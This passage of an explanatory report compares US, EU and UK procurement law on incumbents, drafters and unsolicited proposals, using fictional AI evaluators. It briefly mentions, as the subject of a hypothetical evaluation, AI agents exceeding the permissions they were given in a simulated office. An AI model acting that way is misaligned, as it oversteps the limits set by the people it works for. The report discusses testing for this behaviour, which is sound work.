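4. It has enough detail for the agency to judge whether the work could be worth supporting and could benefit its mission.
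5. It is not an early bid for a known requirement that the agency could buy by competition.
6. It does not address a requirement that the agency has already published.

A new subject alone probably doesn't make a proposal innovative. If Calder offered another set of questions and answers, this time about agents, the agency could reasonably call it a familiar product on a different topic. The hidden opportunities are a better candidate, but Calder would have to explain how its simulated office differs from the environments that other laboratories simulate.

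Independence is harder to judge when the proposer is already a contractor. Calder's staff regularly meet officials to discuss the biological test. If Calder proposed an agent test because its own engineers were worried about agents, the idea is independent. But if an official had informally mentioned that the agency would be buying such a test next year, the proposal starts to look like an early bid for a known requirement, even though the agency has published nothing.

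The FAR also encourages firms to talk to an agency's technical staff before they write a detailed proposal, because this can save both sides time. It does not explain when a conversation becomes government direction. An official who describes the agency's general interests has probably not given direction, since a proposal that responds to a published general statement of needs still counts as independent. But an official who suggests that a test include 40 hidden opportunities instead of 20 has helped design it. The proposal has to name the officials the firm has already contacted, so a contracting officer can ask them what they said.

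#### Sales material, surveys and research calls

An unsolicited proposal must offer new work under a contract. Advertising does not qualify, and neither does an offer to sell a standard commercial product or service as an alternative to something the government already buys. Nextgov's *What are the rules on unsolicited proposals?* (1998) describes a case in which Technical Assessment Systems wrote to the Environmental Protection Agency offering software for sale. GAO agreed with the agency that the letters were not an unsolicited proposal. If an evaluator sent CAISI a price list for its existing tests, that would probably not qualify either. A new configuration of a commercial product can qualify if the firm offers it for further development.

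A "contribution" is an idea that a firm gives the government without offering to work on it. If a Calder scientist emails a friend at the agency to say that somebody should test agents for this behaviour, her email is a contribution or routine technical correspondence. The protections described below apply only to proposals.

A reply to a market survey is not an unsolicited proposal either, because the agency has asked for it. When NIST invited firms in 2024 to describe their abilities, it had already identified chemical and biological evaluations as something it might buy. A response to a broad agency announcement (an open call for research ideas in a general field) is also solicited. Under the FAR, such calls are preferred, and firms should submit unsolicited proposals only for ideas outside the calls' published topics. If NIST opened a call for research on testing AI agents, Calder would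 have to submit its office there, alongside everyone else's ideas.

### From submission to decision

Each agency must have a contact point for unsolicited proposals. This official first quickly checks that the proposal meets the six tests, relates to the agency's mission, has some scientific or technical merit, and includes enough technical and price information for a review. If the proposal fails, the agency must promptly tell the firm why in writing.

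A proposal that passes goes to reviewers, who consider how new and good the method is, what it would contribute to the mission, the abilities of the firm and its key staff, and whether the cost is realistic. Because they have no competing offer to compare it with, they may find Calder's $1.2 million realistic even if another firm would have charged less.

An agency short of AI specialists may want outsiders to read the proposal, and the people best able to judge it will often be competitors such as Rusk. The agency needs a company's written permission to send its proposal outside the government. It needs permission from a university or non-profit only if the proposal carries a restrictive marking. Several AI evaluators are non-profits, so they risk more than companies do by leaving the marking off. Outside reviewers should also promise in writing not to disclose the proposal's contents, but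 a competitor such as Rusk would still know what it says.

The review can lead to rejection, a direct award or an open competition. A firm cannot force an agency to make a direct award, even if the reviewers liked its idea. Nextgov cites a 1988 decision on a protest by S.T. Research, in which GAO left the choice to the agency's discretion.

### Direct award for a unique concept

Even after a favourable review, the contracting officer needs a legal ground for awarding the contract without competition. The review shows only that the work is worth doing, and if that were enough, a firm could avoid competition for any worthwhile project by proposing it first.

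Before negotiating with the proposer alone, the officer must have the favourable review, an approved written justification and funds from the technical office that wants the work. The officer must also follow the public notice rules, but the agency may skip the notice if it would reveal the originality of a research idea. At $1.2 million, Calder's contract would also need the signature of the agency's advocate for competition.

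The justification can rely on a special ground for unsolicited research proposals. The proposal must demonstrate a "unique and innovative concept" or a unique ability to do the research. It must also offer something not otherwise available to the government and not resemble a pending competitive purchase. Under the FAR, a concept is unique and innovative if the government's reviewer believes, based on what they know, that it is original thinking submitted in confidence by one source, that it contains new or changed concepts or methods, that nobody else has submitted it before, and that the government does not already have it.

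Under this definition, the proposer does not have to be the only firm that could do the research. Rusk might be able to build a simulated office just as well, which would be a strong argument against most direct awards, but it does not matter here if the concept came from Calder. The exception rewards the firm for having the idea and telling the government about it first. If agencies always held a competition, firms would have less reason to share original ideas.

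The weakness of this ground is that it depends on the reviewer's knowledge. An official who has not followed research on agents might sincerely think an old method is new. This could happen fairly often in a young field where agencies struggle to hire specialists, and Rusk may not learn of the award in time to point out the mistake.

The ground also covers only research. Building the office and finding out whether it measures anything useful would probably count, but running the finished test on every new model for five years is a service. To buy that service, the agency would need a competition or another ground, such as those for single suppliers and repeat work in the previous section. In a competition, Calder would be an incumbent that had never competed for its first contract, and the usual defence of incumbent advantage is weakest for such a firm.

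### Using the idea in a competition

If an agency wants Calder's office but would like to see other prices, the codified FAR requires it to get Calder's informed consent before basing a call for bids on any part of the proposal, even a general idea, or using any part in negotiations with a rival. Officials also may not disclose information that a proposer has marked as restricted.

The protection does not stop officials from using an idea that is also available from another source without restriction. AI evaluators publish much of their research, so this exception could remove a good deal of the protection. If a university has published a paper on hiding opportunities for misconduct in a simulated office, the agency can base its work statement on that paper. It is less clear whether a paper by Calder counts as "another source". Calder's list of 40 hidden opportunities would still be protected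 if Calder had kept it secret.

A firm also has to submit a proposal in the proper form. Metric Systems sent the Air Force a brochure with no apparent restrictions on its use, and the Air Force published information from it. GAO treated the brochure as marketing material that the agency had no duty to protect, according to Nextgov. Even in a valid proposal, the firm must put a prescribed notice on the title page and mark each sheet it wants to restrict. If the firm uses its own wording, the agency must return the proposal and invite the firm to resubmit it with the prescribed notice.

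These rules make it hard for an agency that likes the idea to act on it. A direct award may be unlawful if the concept is not unique, and expensive even if it is lawful. A competition based on the idea needs Calder's consent, which Calder has little reason to give. Consenting would let Rusk bid with a better understanding of Calder's method, and Calder would receive no payment or preference in return.

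The agency could describe only the problem, asking for "a test of whether AI agents exceed the permissions they were given" and letting each bidder propose a method. That would bring in different approaches but might still break the ban, which covers concepts and ideas as well as data. If officials had never considered this behaviour before they read Calder's proposal, the problem itself may be Calder's idea. The agency would be in a stronger position if a dated internal document showed that its staff had already raised the concern. That document could also weaken Calder's claim to a direct award if it showed that the agency already planned to buy such a test.

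#### The overhauled wording

The FAR rewrite has weakened this ban on its face. The FAR Council posted the new Part 15 on 30 September 2025, in *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), and moved unsolicited proposals from subpart 15.6 to 15.5. The Commerce Department's deviation covers Part 15, so NIST officials now work from the new subpart.

Most of the content is the same, including the six tests, the four conditions for negotiating with the proposer alone, and the warning that a favourable review does not justify an award. But the new text changes "shall not" to "should not" in the rules against officials using a proposer's ideas without consent and disclosing restricted information. The FAR defines "should" as an expected course of action that officials follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. The overhaul generally replaces "shall" with "must" or "will" (National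 Law Review, *RFO Round Two*, 2026), so "should" is unusual here.

The council may not have intended a change in policy. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025), the memorandum that adopted the text for the General Services Administration, describes the subpart only as "reorganized and streamlined" and lists a statute on unsolicited proposals among the requirements that the new part retains. But if a protester complained that an agency had copied its idea, the agency could now argue that officials had a good reason to depart from the expected course. Officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority still risk criminal penalties, but that threat does less to deter an official who uses a general concept without revealing any secret.

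A second change lets an agency refuse to consider a proposal that the firm has sent to more than one agency at the same time or distributed in bulk. Calder might reasonably expect both the Commerce and Defense Departments to want its agent test, but it would be safer to approach them one after the other. In September 2026 the council proposed permanently rewriting Part 15, along with other parts, so the wording could change again.

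### Whether the proposer may bid

Suppose Calder consents, the agency writes a work statement around the simulated office, and Rusk and others prepare to bid. Calder might be an ordinary bidder or a favoured one, or the drafting rule might bar it for supplying material that led to the work statement.

The FAR gives a company that submits an unsolicited proposal no extra points and no right to match a rival's price. The agency may give Calder credit for its working prototype if experience is one of the announced scoring criteria, but it would have to give Rusk the same credit for a comparable prototype.

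Whether Calder is an ordinary bidder or a barred one appears unsettled. The conflict rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation do not mention unsolicited proposals. The rules on unsolicited proposals direct agencies to inform proposers about conflicts of interest, but do not explain how the drafting rule applies to them. Lucent, Aetna and the other leading decisions on firms that shaped a requirement concern firms the government had hired to help.

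#### The argument for barring the proposer

The drafting rule applies to a contractor that provides material "leading directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement. If officials copy the description of the office from Calder's proposal into a call for bids six weeks later, the proposal has led to the work statement directly and without delay. Calder also holds a government contract for the biological test, so it is a contractor in the ordinary sense.

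The harm to competitors is the same as if the agency had paid Calder for advice. Calder designed the office around its own software and staff and has known the content of the requirement for months. Rusk would have to learn another firm's method while Calder refined its bid. An officer who wanted to exclude Calder could also rely on the general authority GAO recognised in Lucent, because the FAR states that conflicts may arise in situations its rules do not cover.

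#### The argument for letting it bid

The rule covers material only if it leads *predictably* to a work statement, and a valid unsolicited proposal can hardly do so. The proposer wants a direct contract, and its proposal cannot be an early bid for a known need that the agency could meet by competition. When Calder wrote to the agency, neither side could expect the letter to become the specification for an open competition. In the FAR's rocket fuel example, by contrast, both parties knew from the start that the agency would use the company's work to choose a supplier.

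The main reason for the rule is also weaker here. The FAR bars drafters so that the government can trust their advice, but officials reading an unsolicited proposal know that Calder is recommending its own product and can discount what it says. In every FAR example in which a firm loses later work because it helped define that work, the firm had a contract to define it.

A bar would also discourage the proposals that the FAR is meant to encourage. If Calder lost the right to compete by consenting to a competition, it would refuse, and the agency would have to choose between a direct award and no test. If Calder's other two arguments fail, it can still argue that it developed the office, so the exception for development and design work may protect it even if its proposal counts as material leading to the work statement.

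#### Small differences in the facts

The case for letting Calder bid seems stronger, at least if it sends a proposal, consents to its use and then stays out of the drafting. Its position would be much worse if it kept helping after the agency had decided to open the work to competition. Suppose an official asks how many hidden opportunities a good test needs, and Calder sends ten pages of recommended minimum standards. Both sides would know by then what the agency will use the pages for, so the pages would lead predictably to the work statement. Calder would also be advising the agency at that point, rather than making it an offer.

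The word "contractor" could lead to different treatment of identical proposals. If Rusk had never held a government contract and had sent the same proposal as Calder, it could argue that the rule did not apply to it. Yet Calder's unrelated contract for biological tests does not seem to make its proposal more harmful. The definition proposed in January 2025 would remove this difference, because it covers only influence that a firm has while performing a government contract. Both firms would fall outside it, unless Calder had developed the proposal as part of its biological work.

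Calder could also have an information advantage over Rusk. If the agency had rejected an earlier version of Calder's proposal, it would have had to explain its reasons in writing. A letter criticising Calder's scoring method would help Calder write a better bid, and Rusk would not have seen it. The agency could avoid a complaint about unequal access to information by giving all bidders the substance of its comments, without revealing anything Calder had restricted.

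A contracting officer therefore has to look closely at what happened after the proposal arrived. In a protest by MANDEX, GAO agreed that an agency had failed to reasonably identify and evaluate potential conflicts, and noted that the FAR tells officers to examine the particular facts. An officer who interviewed the officials involved, compared the work statement with the proposal and wrote down the reasons could probably defend either decision. If the officer let Calder bid, Rusk could still challenge the simulated office requirement as unduly restrictive.

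Calder could protect itself by asking for a written answer before it consented. The agency has a reason to give one because it needs the consent. Answering would make the officer consider the conflict before the competition began, and the answer would be evidence of that, though it would not bind GAO.

### Systems that reward the proposer

Some countries deal with the same problem in infrastructure by openly rewarding the proposer. A company that suggests a toll road or an airport has usually paid for traffic studies and designs, and it would be reluctant to do so if a rival could win the project without paying for that work. Chile has added a small bonus to the proposer's score when it tenders such a project. The Philippines has used a right to match, under which the government invites rival offers and lets the original proposer keep the project by matching the best one.

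The third terminal at Manila's main airport is a well-known example of the right to match. A company called Asia's Emerging Dragon proposed the project in 1994, and the government invited competing offers. A rival consortium offered the same share of revenue but guaranteed payments of 17.75 billion pesos over 27 years, compared with the company's 135 million. Asia's Emerging Dragon had 30 working days to match this and did not, so the consortium won.

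The invitation produced a far better offer on paper, so a right to match does not always keep rivals away. But in 2003 the Philippine Supreme Court declared the contract void, partly because the winning consortium had not had enough capital to qualify as a bidder. This outcome fits the main theoretical objection to matching rights. A rival pays to prepare a bid but wins only if the proposer, who knows the project better, thinks the price is not worth matching. Cautious firms may therefore stay away, and those that bid and win are more likely to have promised too much. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens, and the Manila contract had other legal defects.

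A bonus discourages rivals less than a right to match does, because they can calculate in advance how much better their offers must be. It would also suit AI evaluation better, since a right to match works best when bidders compete on a single number such as price. Calder could match Rusk's price but could not easily match a better experimental design without copying it.

A modest bonus would give Calder a reason to consent to a competition, which the American rules do not. But evaluators would then have an incentive to propose many tests early so they could collect the bonus later, and an agency with few specialists would have to decide which ideas were new. A flat payment for using the idea would not affect the scores, although the agency would still have to decide what the idea was worth before anyone had shown that the test worked.

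## European and British duties to level the competition

European Union law applies one principle, the equal treatment of bidders, to incumbents, drafters and advisers. When a bidder already holds the work, EU law requires more of the buyer than American law does, because the buyer may have to share the incumbent's knowledge even if officials never favoured the incumbent. But EU law is more lenient toward a firm that helped write the requirement, because the buyer must look for other remedies and let the firm defend itself before rejecting it. Britain followed the EU rules until February 2025, and the Act that replaced them keeps much of their substance.

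### What equal treatment means

Under the principle of equal treatment, a buyer must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, unless it has an objective reason. Every bidder must therefore have an equal opportunity when it writes its bid.

If Calder, the fictional evaluator, helped an agency prepare a competition, it is not in the same situation as its rival Rusk. A buyer may breach the principle of equal treatment by ignoring this difference or by reacting to it too harshly. A Belgian rule was too harsh because it excluded firms that had done preparatory work without letting them show that this would not distort competition.

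### Why Belgium's automatic ban failed

In March 1999 Belgium issued two royal decrees, one on public contracts in general and one on contracts for water, energy, transport and telecommunications. Under these decrees, anyone a public body had instructed to carry out "research, experiments, studies or development" for a project could not bid for the resulting contract. The main exceptions were contracts for both the design and the execution of a project, and some that the buyer negotiated without advertising.

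The decrees allowed a parent, subsidiary or sister company of the firm to bid if it proved that it had gained no unfair advantage, and the buyer had to give it at least 12 days to produce evidence. The firm that had done the preparatory work could not bid, even if it had such evidence.

Fabricom, a contractor that regularly bid for public work in these sectors, asked Belgium's highest administrative court to annul the rules. It was challenging the ban itself rather than a decision to exclude it from a particular contract. The Belgian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, whether the procurement directives allowed such a ban. The Court of Justice ruled in *Fabricom SA v Belgian State* (2005) that they did not.

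The judges accepted Belgium's concern that a firm which has done preparatory work may know more about the contract than its rivals do, and may have influenced the terms in its own favour "without even intending to do so". American lawyers call these problems unequal access to information and biased ground rules. The court held that, because of these risks, equal treatment does not require a buyer to treat such a firm exactly like any other bidder.

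The ban failed because it was disproportionate. It gave the firm no opportunity to show that neither problem had arisen in its case, so it could exclude a bidder whose participation posed no risk to competition. Austria and Finland had supported Fabricom, arguing that a case-by-case assessment would protect the other bidders just as well.

The Belgian court also asked whether the answer would change if the directives concerned only private firms, or only firms that had been paid for their help. The judges replied that the directives were not limited in this way, and added that a ban of this kind could not single out private or paid firms. A university that advised an agency for free is therefore in the same position as a paid consultancy. By contrast, the American proposal of January 2025 would cover only influence that a firm had while performing a government contract.

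The decrees also set no deadline for deciding whether a connected company could bid. The court held that a buyer with all the information it needs may not wait until it has examined the bids to decide, because the company might then be unable to get a mistake corrected. The ruling concerned connected companies, but the same reasoning seems to protect Calder. If officials know that Calder proposed the threshold, they should decide whether it may compete before it spends months on a bid.

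*Fabricom* leaves open how a firm can prove that its experience did not harm competition. Calder cannot show what it would have bid without its inside knowledge, but it could show that Rusk had received the same papers, or that officials had considered several thresholds and had their own reasons for choosing one. An automatic ban is easier to administer and easier for firms to plan around, since they know in advance which competitions an advisory contract will exclude them from. The American drafting rule has these advantages, although its exceptions and waivers make it less absolute than the Belgian one.

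European law would have given Lucent more protection in the dispute over radios for Iraq. Before excluding Lucent, the buyer would have had to consider the company's claim that it could not benefit from the specification it had written, though the buyer might well have rejected that claim.

### Share the information, allow time, exclude last

The EU later wrote the *Fabricom* approach into its main procurement law for national governments. Article 40, on preliminary market consultations, lets a buyer take advice from independent experts, public authorities or companies in the market, and use it to plan and run a purchase. The advice must not distort competition or lead to discrimination or a lack of transparency. This is stricter than the 1994 world trade agreement on government procurement, to which the United States also belongs. That agreement barred advice from interested firms only where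 it had the effect of *precluding* competition.

Article 41 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) applies once an adviser wants to bid. It covers any bidder that advised the buyer or was otherwise involved in preparing the purchase, and any company related to that bidder. The advice need not have been part of a formal consultation. The buyer must then take appropriate measures to protect competition:

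1. It must give the other bidders the relevant information that it exchanged with the firm, or that resulted from the firm's involvement.
2. It must allow enough time for bids.
3. It may exclude the firm only if nothing else would secure equal treatment, and it must first let the firm prove that its involvement cannot distort competition.

The buyer must also record what it did in its report on the procedure. Sanchez-Graells, in *Prior involvement of candidates or tenderers under Reg. 41*, says the article codifies *Fabricom*. He compares the firm's right of reply to that of a bidder whose price looks suspiciously low, which may explain the price before the buyer rejects the offer.

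If Calder's second competition took place in France or Germany, the buyer would have to send Rusk the advice Calder gave on the threshold, the virologists' scores behind it and any relevant correspondence with officials. It would also have to give Rusk time to study them. If Calder had worked with the material for two years, a deadline adequate for an ordinary purchase might be too short.

These two measures address Calder's information advantage, but not the other concern in *Fabricom*, that a firm may have shaped the terms in its own favour. Rusk could read every document and still have to meet a threshold that suits Calder's kind of test. But sharing information and allowing enough time are only the minimum that Article 41 requires. The buyer could also ask scientists with no stake in the contract whether the threshold is sound, and change it if they object. If it did nothing about a threshold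 that clearly favoured Calder, Rusk would have a good argument that the buyer's measures were not "appropriate".

Article 41 also depends on the buyer knowing what information it exchanged with the firm. This is simple when Calder has written a report, but much harder when a few evaluators have been talking to the same officials at workshops for years, because nobody will have kept notes of most of those conversations.

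### The rule on incumbents

Article 41 concerns firms that helped prepare a purchase, which an incumbent may not have done. The rule on incumbents comes mainly from case law, in particular *Evropaïki Dynamiki v Commission* (2008), decided by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court).

The dispute was about CORDIS, the Commission's information service on EU research. Intrasoft had provided all its support services since 1998. In November 2002 the Commission opened a competition for a new version, divided into lots. Trasys won the lot for developing the technical infrastructure with a bid of about €5.5 million, and planned to subcontract at least 35% of the work to Intrasoft. Evropaïki Dynamiki, a Greek company that had bid about €6.1 million, sued.

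#### The unpaid handover

The Commission required the winner to spend up to three unpaid months learning the old system. Evropaïki Dynamiki objected that a bidder working with Intrasoft would have lower costs because Intrasoft already knew the system.

The court agreed that such a bidder might have an advantage, but called it an "inherent de facto advantage", which arises whenever a buyer reopens bidding on work that a single firm has been doing. Removing it completely would take money and effort from the buyer. The court therefore required the buyer to neutralise an incumbent's potential advantages only to the extent that this is technically easy, is economically acceptable, and does not infringe the rights of the incumbent or of a bidder connected to it.

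Paying for the handover failed the economic condition because the Commission was still paying Intrasoft to run CORDIS during those months and would have paid twice for one service. A European agency could likewise ask Rusk to spend an unpaid month learning to run Calder's test, as long as Calder was still under contract and running it.

#### The source code

The complaint about information succeeded. The Commission had technical specifications for the CORDIS databases before the competition opened, but it released them in stages, some only six weeks before the deadline. It never gave bidders the source code for the programs that ran the service. Trasys had access to this information through Intrasoft from the start.

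The Commission argued that bidders would not need the source code until the handover, but it admitted at the hearing that neither intellectual property rights nor anything else had prevented it from sharing the code. It also said that some documents had not been ready when the competition opened. The court replied that the Commission could have waited to open the competition until they were ready. The Commission should have shared the material, because doing so would have been easy, cheap and harmless to Intrasoft's rights.

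Evropaïki Dynamiki still had to show that the missing information might have changed the result. The Commission had ranked bids by dividing their quality points by their price in millions of euros:

| | Quality points | Price | Points per million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trasys | 69.6 | €5,543,392 | 12.56 |
| Evropaïki Dynamiki | 62.0 | €6,095,001 | 10.17 |
| Evropaïki Dynamiki with full marks for technical merit | 75.4 | €6,095,001 | 12.37 |

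The company would not have won the contract even with full marks for technical merit, so the information could have mattered only through the price. The company used Cocomo2, a standard tool for estimating programming effort from factors including the amount of code and the team's familiarity with it. Its estimate for 5,000 lines of code was 15.4 months of one person's work for a team that knew CORDIS very well and 25.9 months for a team that hardly knew it.

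The Commission objected that Evropaïki Dynamiki was an experienced firm and should have rated its familiarity as average. The court found that this still gave 19.8 months, so full information would have cut the effort by about 22%. If the whole price had fallen by the same proportion, the company would have scored about 13.1 and beaten Trasys. The court annulled the award because the company had lost a chance of winning, and did not need to find that it would have won.

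The victory was of limited practical use because it came more than four years after the award and the court could not order the Commission to score the bids again.

The court found no proven harm from one of the late disclosures. The Commission had bought a search program called Autonomy during the competition and told most bidders about it only a month before the deadline. The court reasoned that bidders were free to propose any search tool and that the Commission had praised a bid that proposed a different one.

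#### Limits of the rule

Later challengers have found that an incumbent's success is not enough to prove unequal treatment. In a later European Dynamics case, summarised by the legal news site Local Government Lawyer, the court wanted further evidence that the buyer had favoured the incumbent. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes Proof IT's failed challenge against the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency. Nothing in the scoring report suggested that the winner had benefited from its earlier dealings with the institute. Proof IT had also worked for the institute, and its own bid had presented the knowledge it had gained as a strength.

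The European rule is still more demanding than the American one, under which an agency generally need not offset an advantage that it did not create unfairly. Intrasoft knew the CORDIS source code from its own work, and GAO might well have called that ordinary incumbent advantage. An American challenger would probably have had to argue that the call for bids did not contain enough information to compete. In Europe the test is whether the buyer could easily have provided more information.

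### Applying the conditions to a secret AI test

Suppose a European agency holds Calder's 300 secret questions on dangerous laboratory work, and Rusk asks to see them before bidding to update and run the test. Rusk needs them for much the same reason that Evropaïki Dynamiki needed the source code. Without them, Rusk has to guess how many questions are too easy and how long the rest take to mark.

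**Technically easy.** Copying a file of 300 questions takes seconds, but keeping the questions from AI developers afterwards is difficult. The agency could let each bidder read them in a secure room, under an agreement not to copy or reuse them. That is harder than sending out a CD-ROM, as the Commission did with its technical documents, but an agency that already handles sensitive material may be able to manage it. Much of what Rusk needs is easier to share, including the number of questions by topic and format, the average marking time and the percentage that recent models answered correctly.

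Whether disclosure is economically acceptable depends mainly on the risk of having to replace the test. If, hypothetically, each question cost €1,000 to write and check, a leak of 300 questions could cost the agency €300,000, perhaps more than it would gain from an extra competitor. But the new contract will replace the questions that have become too easy. Giving these old questions to bidders would cost little and show them the style and standard of the test, as long as the questions do not contain dangerous information.

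Whether Calder can object to the agency showing its questions to a rival depends on the first contract. If the agency owns the questions, Calder has little ground to object. If Calder kept ownership and gave the agency only a licence to use them, showing them to a rival would probably infringe Calder's rights, and the agency could not be required to do it. In the CORDIS case, the tender documents required the new contractor to hand over its source code and documentation to the next contractor. An agency that wants real competition for its second contract should put a similar clause in its first, and state that it may also show material to bidders before the award.

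Together, the conditions would probably not require the agency to release the live questions, but they would require it to release a good description of the test and, usually, the retired questions. If the agency refused to release either the description or the retired questions, it would be in much the same position as the Commission was in 2003. The results of tests on unreleased models are a further difficulty, because they may belong partly to the developer, whose confidentiality the agency has to respect even if Calder does not object.

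### The AI Office's rulebook

The directive binds national authorities, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which buys under the EU's Financial Regulation, most recently recast in 2024. The regulation's detailed procurement rules are meant to hold EU institutions to the same standards as national buyers, and Article 163 requires transparency, proportionality, equal treatment and non-discrimination in every contract.

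Article 143(1)(c) now requires the Commission to reject a bidder that was involved in preparing documents used in the award procedure if this breaches equal treatment in a way "that cannot be remedied otherwise". The Commission must first let the firm prove that there is no breach. It must also give the other participants the relevant information from the firm's involvement. This follows *Fabricom*, except that Article 143 refers to preparing documents, while Article 41 of the directive also covers giving advice. A firm that only spoke at a Commission workshop could argue that it had not prepared any document, but the argument would be weak if officials had copied its slides into the specification.

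Rejection under Article 143 applies only to the competition in question, so an evaluator rejected because it advised on the documents can bid for the next one. Exclusion for misconduct such as fraud, by contrast, can keep a firm out of EU-funded contracts for years, and the Commission may publish it.

Article 143 also requires the Commission to reject a bidder with "professional conflicting interests which may negatively affect the performance of the contract". Calder, which in the earlier example earns a third of its income from the developer Orrin, could be rejected on this ground if the contract involved testing Orrin's models. Bidders must declare whether they are in any of these situations. The AI Office has a strong reason to check the declarations, because if an evaluator had worked for a competitor, a developer facing enforcement would be quick to point it out.

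The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, may take part in procurement, but the articles on exclusion and rejection, including Article 143, do not apply to it. If it helped write an AI tender and then bid, a rival would have to rely on the general principle of equal treatment.

The Commission's Practical Guide, which covers contracts in its work outside the EU, starts from a stricter position. Local Government Lawyer reports that the guide generally presumes that a company which prepared a purchase may not compete for work based on it. The company can rebut this presumption, so the guide is compatible with *Fabricom*, but the burden is on the company from the start. Article 143 does not mention a presumption, and the AI Office would have to show that it had considered other remedies.

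These rules may change, because the Commission's legislative programme for 2026 includes a Public Procurement Act meant to replace the 2014 directives. The Act would need agreement from the European Parliament and the member states, and then time to take effect, so Articles 40 and 41 still applied in December 2026. The Commission can amend the detailed procurement rules in the Financial Regulation's first annex to keep them in line with changes to the directives. Changing Article 143, which is in the regulation's main text, would need new legislation.

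### Britain's Procurement Act

Section 16 of Britain's Procurement Act 2023, *Preliminary market engagement*, lets a ministry consult suppliers before it advertises a contract. The ministry may do this to develop its requirements, design the award criteria, prepare the tender documents or find out who could do the work, among other purposes. It must take steps to ensure that participating suppliers do not gain an unfair advantage and that competition is not otherwise distorted.

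If the ministry considers that a supplier has gained an unfair advantage by taking part, and that the advantage cannot be avoided, it must exclude the supplier. The supplier is then ineligible for a direct award on the ordinary grounds, so a ministry cannot easily exclude an evaluator, abandon the competition and then hire that evaluator directly.

The UK Government's *Preliminary Market Engagement* (2024) explains how to apply the section. Whether a conversation counts as market engagement depends on its purpose, not its form. It would count if an official at the AI Security Institute asked an evaluator over coffee how many participants the next uplift study should have. The guidance recommends that ministries record what they tell suppliers and hear from them, and include the useful parts in the tender documents. It also recommends that they decide in advance how to protect suppliers' confidential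 information and intellectual property. This would be the time for evaluators to mark a test design as confidential.

A ministry must either publish a notice about its market engagement or explain in the later tender notice why it did not. The guidance gives national security as an example of a good reason not to publish, which would apply to some work on AI misuse. A ministry can also publish the notice after the engagement and include what it learned. Rivals can raise concerns with the ministry or with the government's Procurement Review Unit.

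Unlike the EU rules, section 16 does not give the supplier an express right to prove that its involvement did no harm. An evaluator facing exclusion could still argue that the ministry had failed to treat suppliers fairly or had overlooked an obvious remedy.

The section does not apply to contracts below the threshold, such as SaferAI's review of the Institute's methods. According to the guidance, talks before a direct award, or before an order under a framework agreement, also do not legally count as preliminary market engagement. The Act's general objectives, including sharing information and acting with integrity, still apply to these talks.

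#### Conflict assessments

Calder's advice on the threshold might fall outside section 16 too, if Calder gave it under the first contract, before anyone was considering a second purchase. A British ministry would then have to rely on the Act's rules on conflicts of interest. These require it to take all reasonable steps to identify and mitigate actual and potential conflicts, and to prepare a conflicts assessment before it publishes a tender notice or transparency notice.

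As the case of Mila showed, these rules treat a person who influences a purchasing decision as acting for the ministry. An evaluator that helps shape a tender while planning to bid for it therefore has a conflict of interest. The ministry can require precautions, such as separating the staff who advised on the tender from those who write the bid. The ministry must exclude the evaluator if the conflict gives it an unfair advantage that cannot be avoided, or if the evaluator refuses to take the necessary precautions.

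The conflict rules fit Calder's work for Orrin less well. They focus on people who influence the purchase, while the danger here is that Calder will write a lenient report after winning the contract. A ministry would probably have to address this in the bidding conditions or the contract terms. The AI Office could rely on Article 143.

Courts have had few chances to interpret these provisions since the Act took effect. The government's guidance describes sections 16 and 17 as similar to the 2015 regulations, which copied Articles 40 and 41, so earlier judgments are likely to remain useful, especially on what counts as an unfair advantage. The Act has no special rule for incumbents, but a ministry must treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. A court could read the three conditions from the CORDIS case into that duty, but would not have to.

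### Four cases compared

The European and British rules differ most from the American ones on unsolicited proposals. Under the American procedure, an agency normally needs the proposer's consent to use its idea, and neither the EU directive nor the British Act has an equivalent. If a European agency built a competition around Calder's simulated office, Calder would probably count as having been involved in preparing it, and the agency's first duty would be to share the relevant information with Rusk. Calder could still mark trade secrets as confidential, but it would have less control over the general idea.

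In the table, each firm wants to bid in a later competition for the work.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | May bid. The agency can leave the advantage alone unless it is unfair, for example because of favouritism or unequal access to information. | May bid. The buyer must neutralise the advantage where this is easy, affordable and consistent with the incumbent's rights. | May bid. The Act has no special rule, but the ministry must treat suppliers equally and consider sharing information. |
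| Firm that drafted the requirement | Barred from supplying the work unless an exception or waiver applies. | May bid if shared information, extra time or other measures are enough. Rejection is a last resort, after the firm has had a chance to reply. | May bid unless it has an unfair advantage that cannot be avoided. The ministry must then exclude it. |
| Adviser in market engagement | Normally may bid. At risk if its material leads directly, predictably and without delay to the work statement. | Same rule as for the drafter, but sharing what the firm said will usually be enough. | Same rule as for the drafter. The ministry must publish a notice of the engagement or explain why it did not. |
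| Firm that made an unsolicited proposal | Probably may bid if it stayed out of the drafting, but the law is unsettled. The agency normally needs its consent to use the idea. | No special procedure. Probably treated like an adviser if the buyer used the proposal. | No special procedure. Talks that help shape the requirement probably count as market engagement. |

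## What competed purchases of AI evaluations show

The European duty to share an incumbent's knowledge helps newcomers only when the buyer holds a new competition. NIST, DSIT and the European Commission each ran a competition for AI evaluations in 2025. Because these purchases are recent, they are better evidence of how a firm becomes an incumbent than of how hard it will be to replace.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
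|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical and biological tests | Hacking and autonomous behaviour | Five kinds of risk, plus testing software |
| Procedure | Open competition under simplified rules | Competition among suppliers on a standing list | Call for tenders in six lots |
| Value | Up to $3 million | £5 million | €9.08 million |
| Bids | Not in the award notice | 18 | Not in the winners' announcements |
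| Result | Five suppliers, August 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK, July 2025 | Different teams for different risks, announced during 2026 |

### Five American suppliers and no incumbent

In its April 2025 notice on chemical and biological evaluations, NIST told bidders that "there is no incumbent Contractor." It opened the competition to everyone, with no work reserved for small businesses. In August, it announced a mixed group of five winners: Deloitte, one of the world's largest consultancies; SecureBio, a small biosecurity non-profit; Battelle, the research organisation behind the winning bid in the Lovelace case; Frontier Design Group, a consultancy in Virginia; and Signature Science, a scientific services company in Texas.

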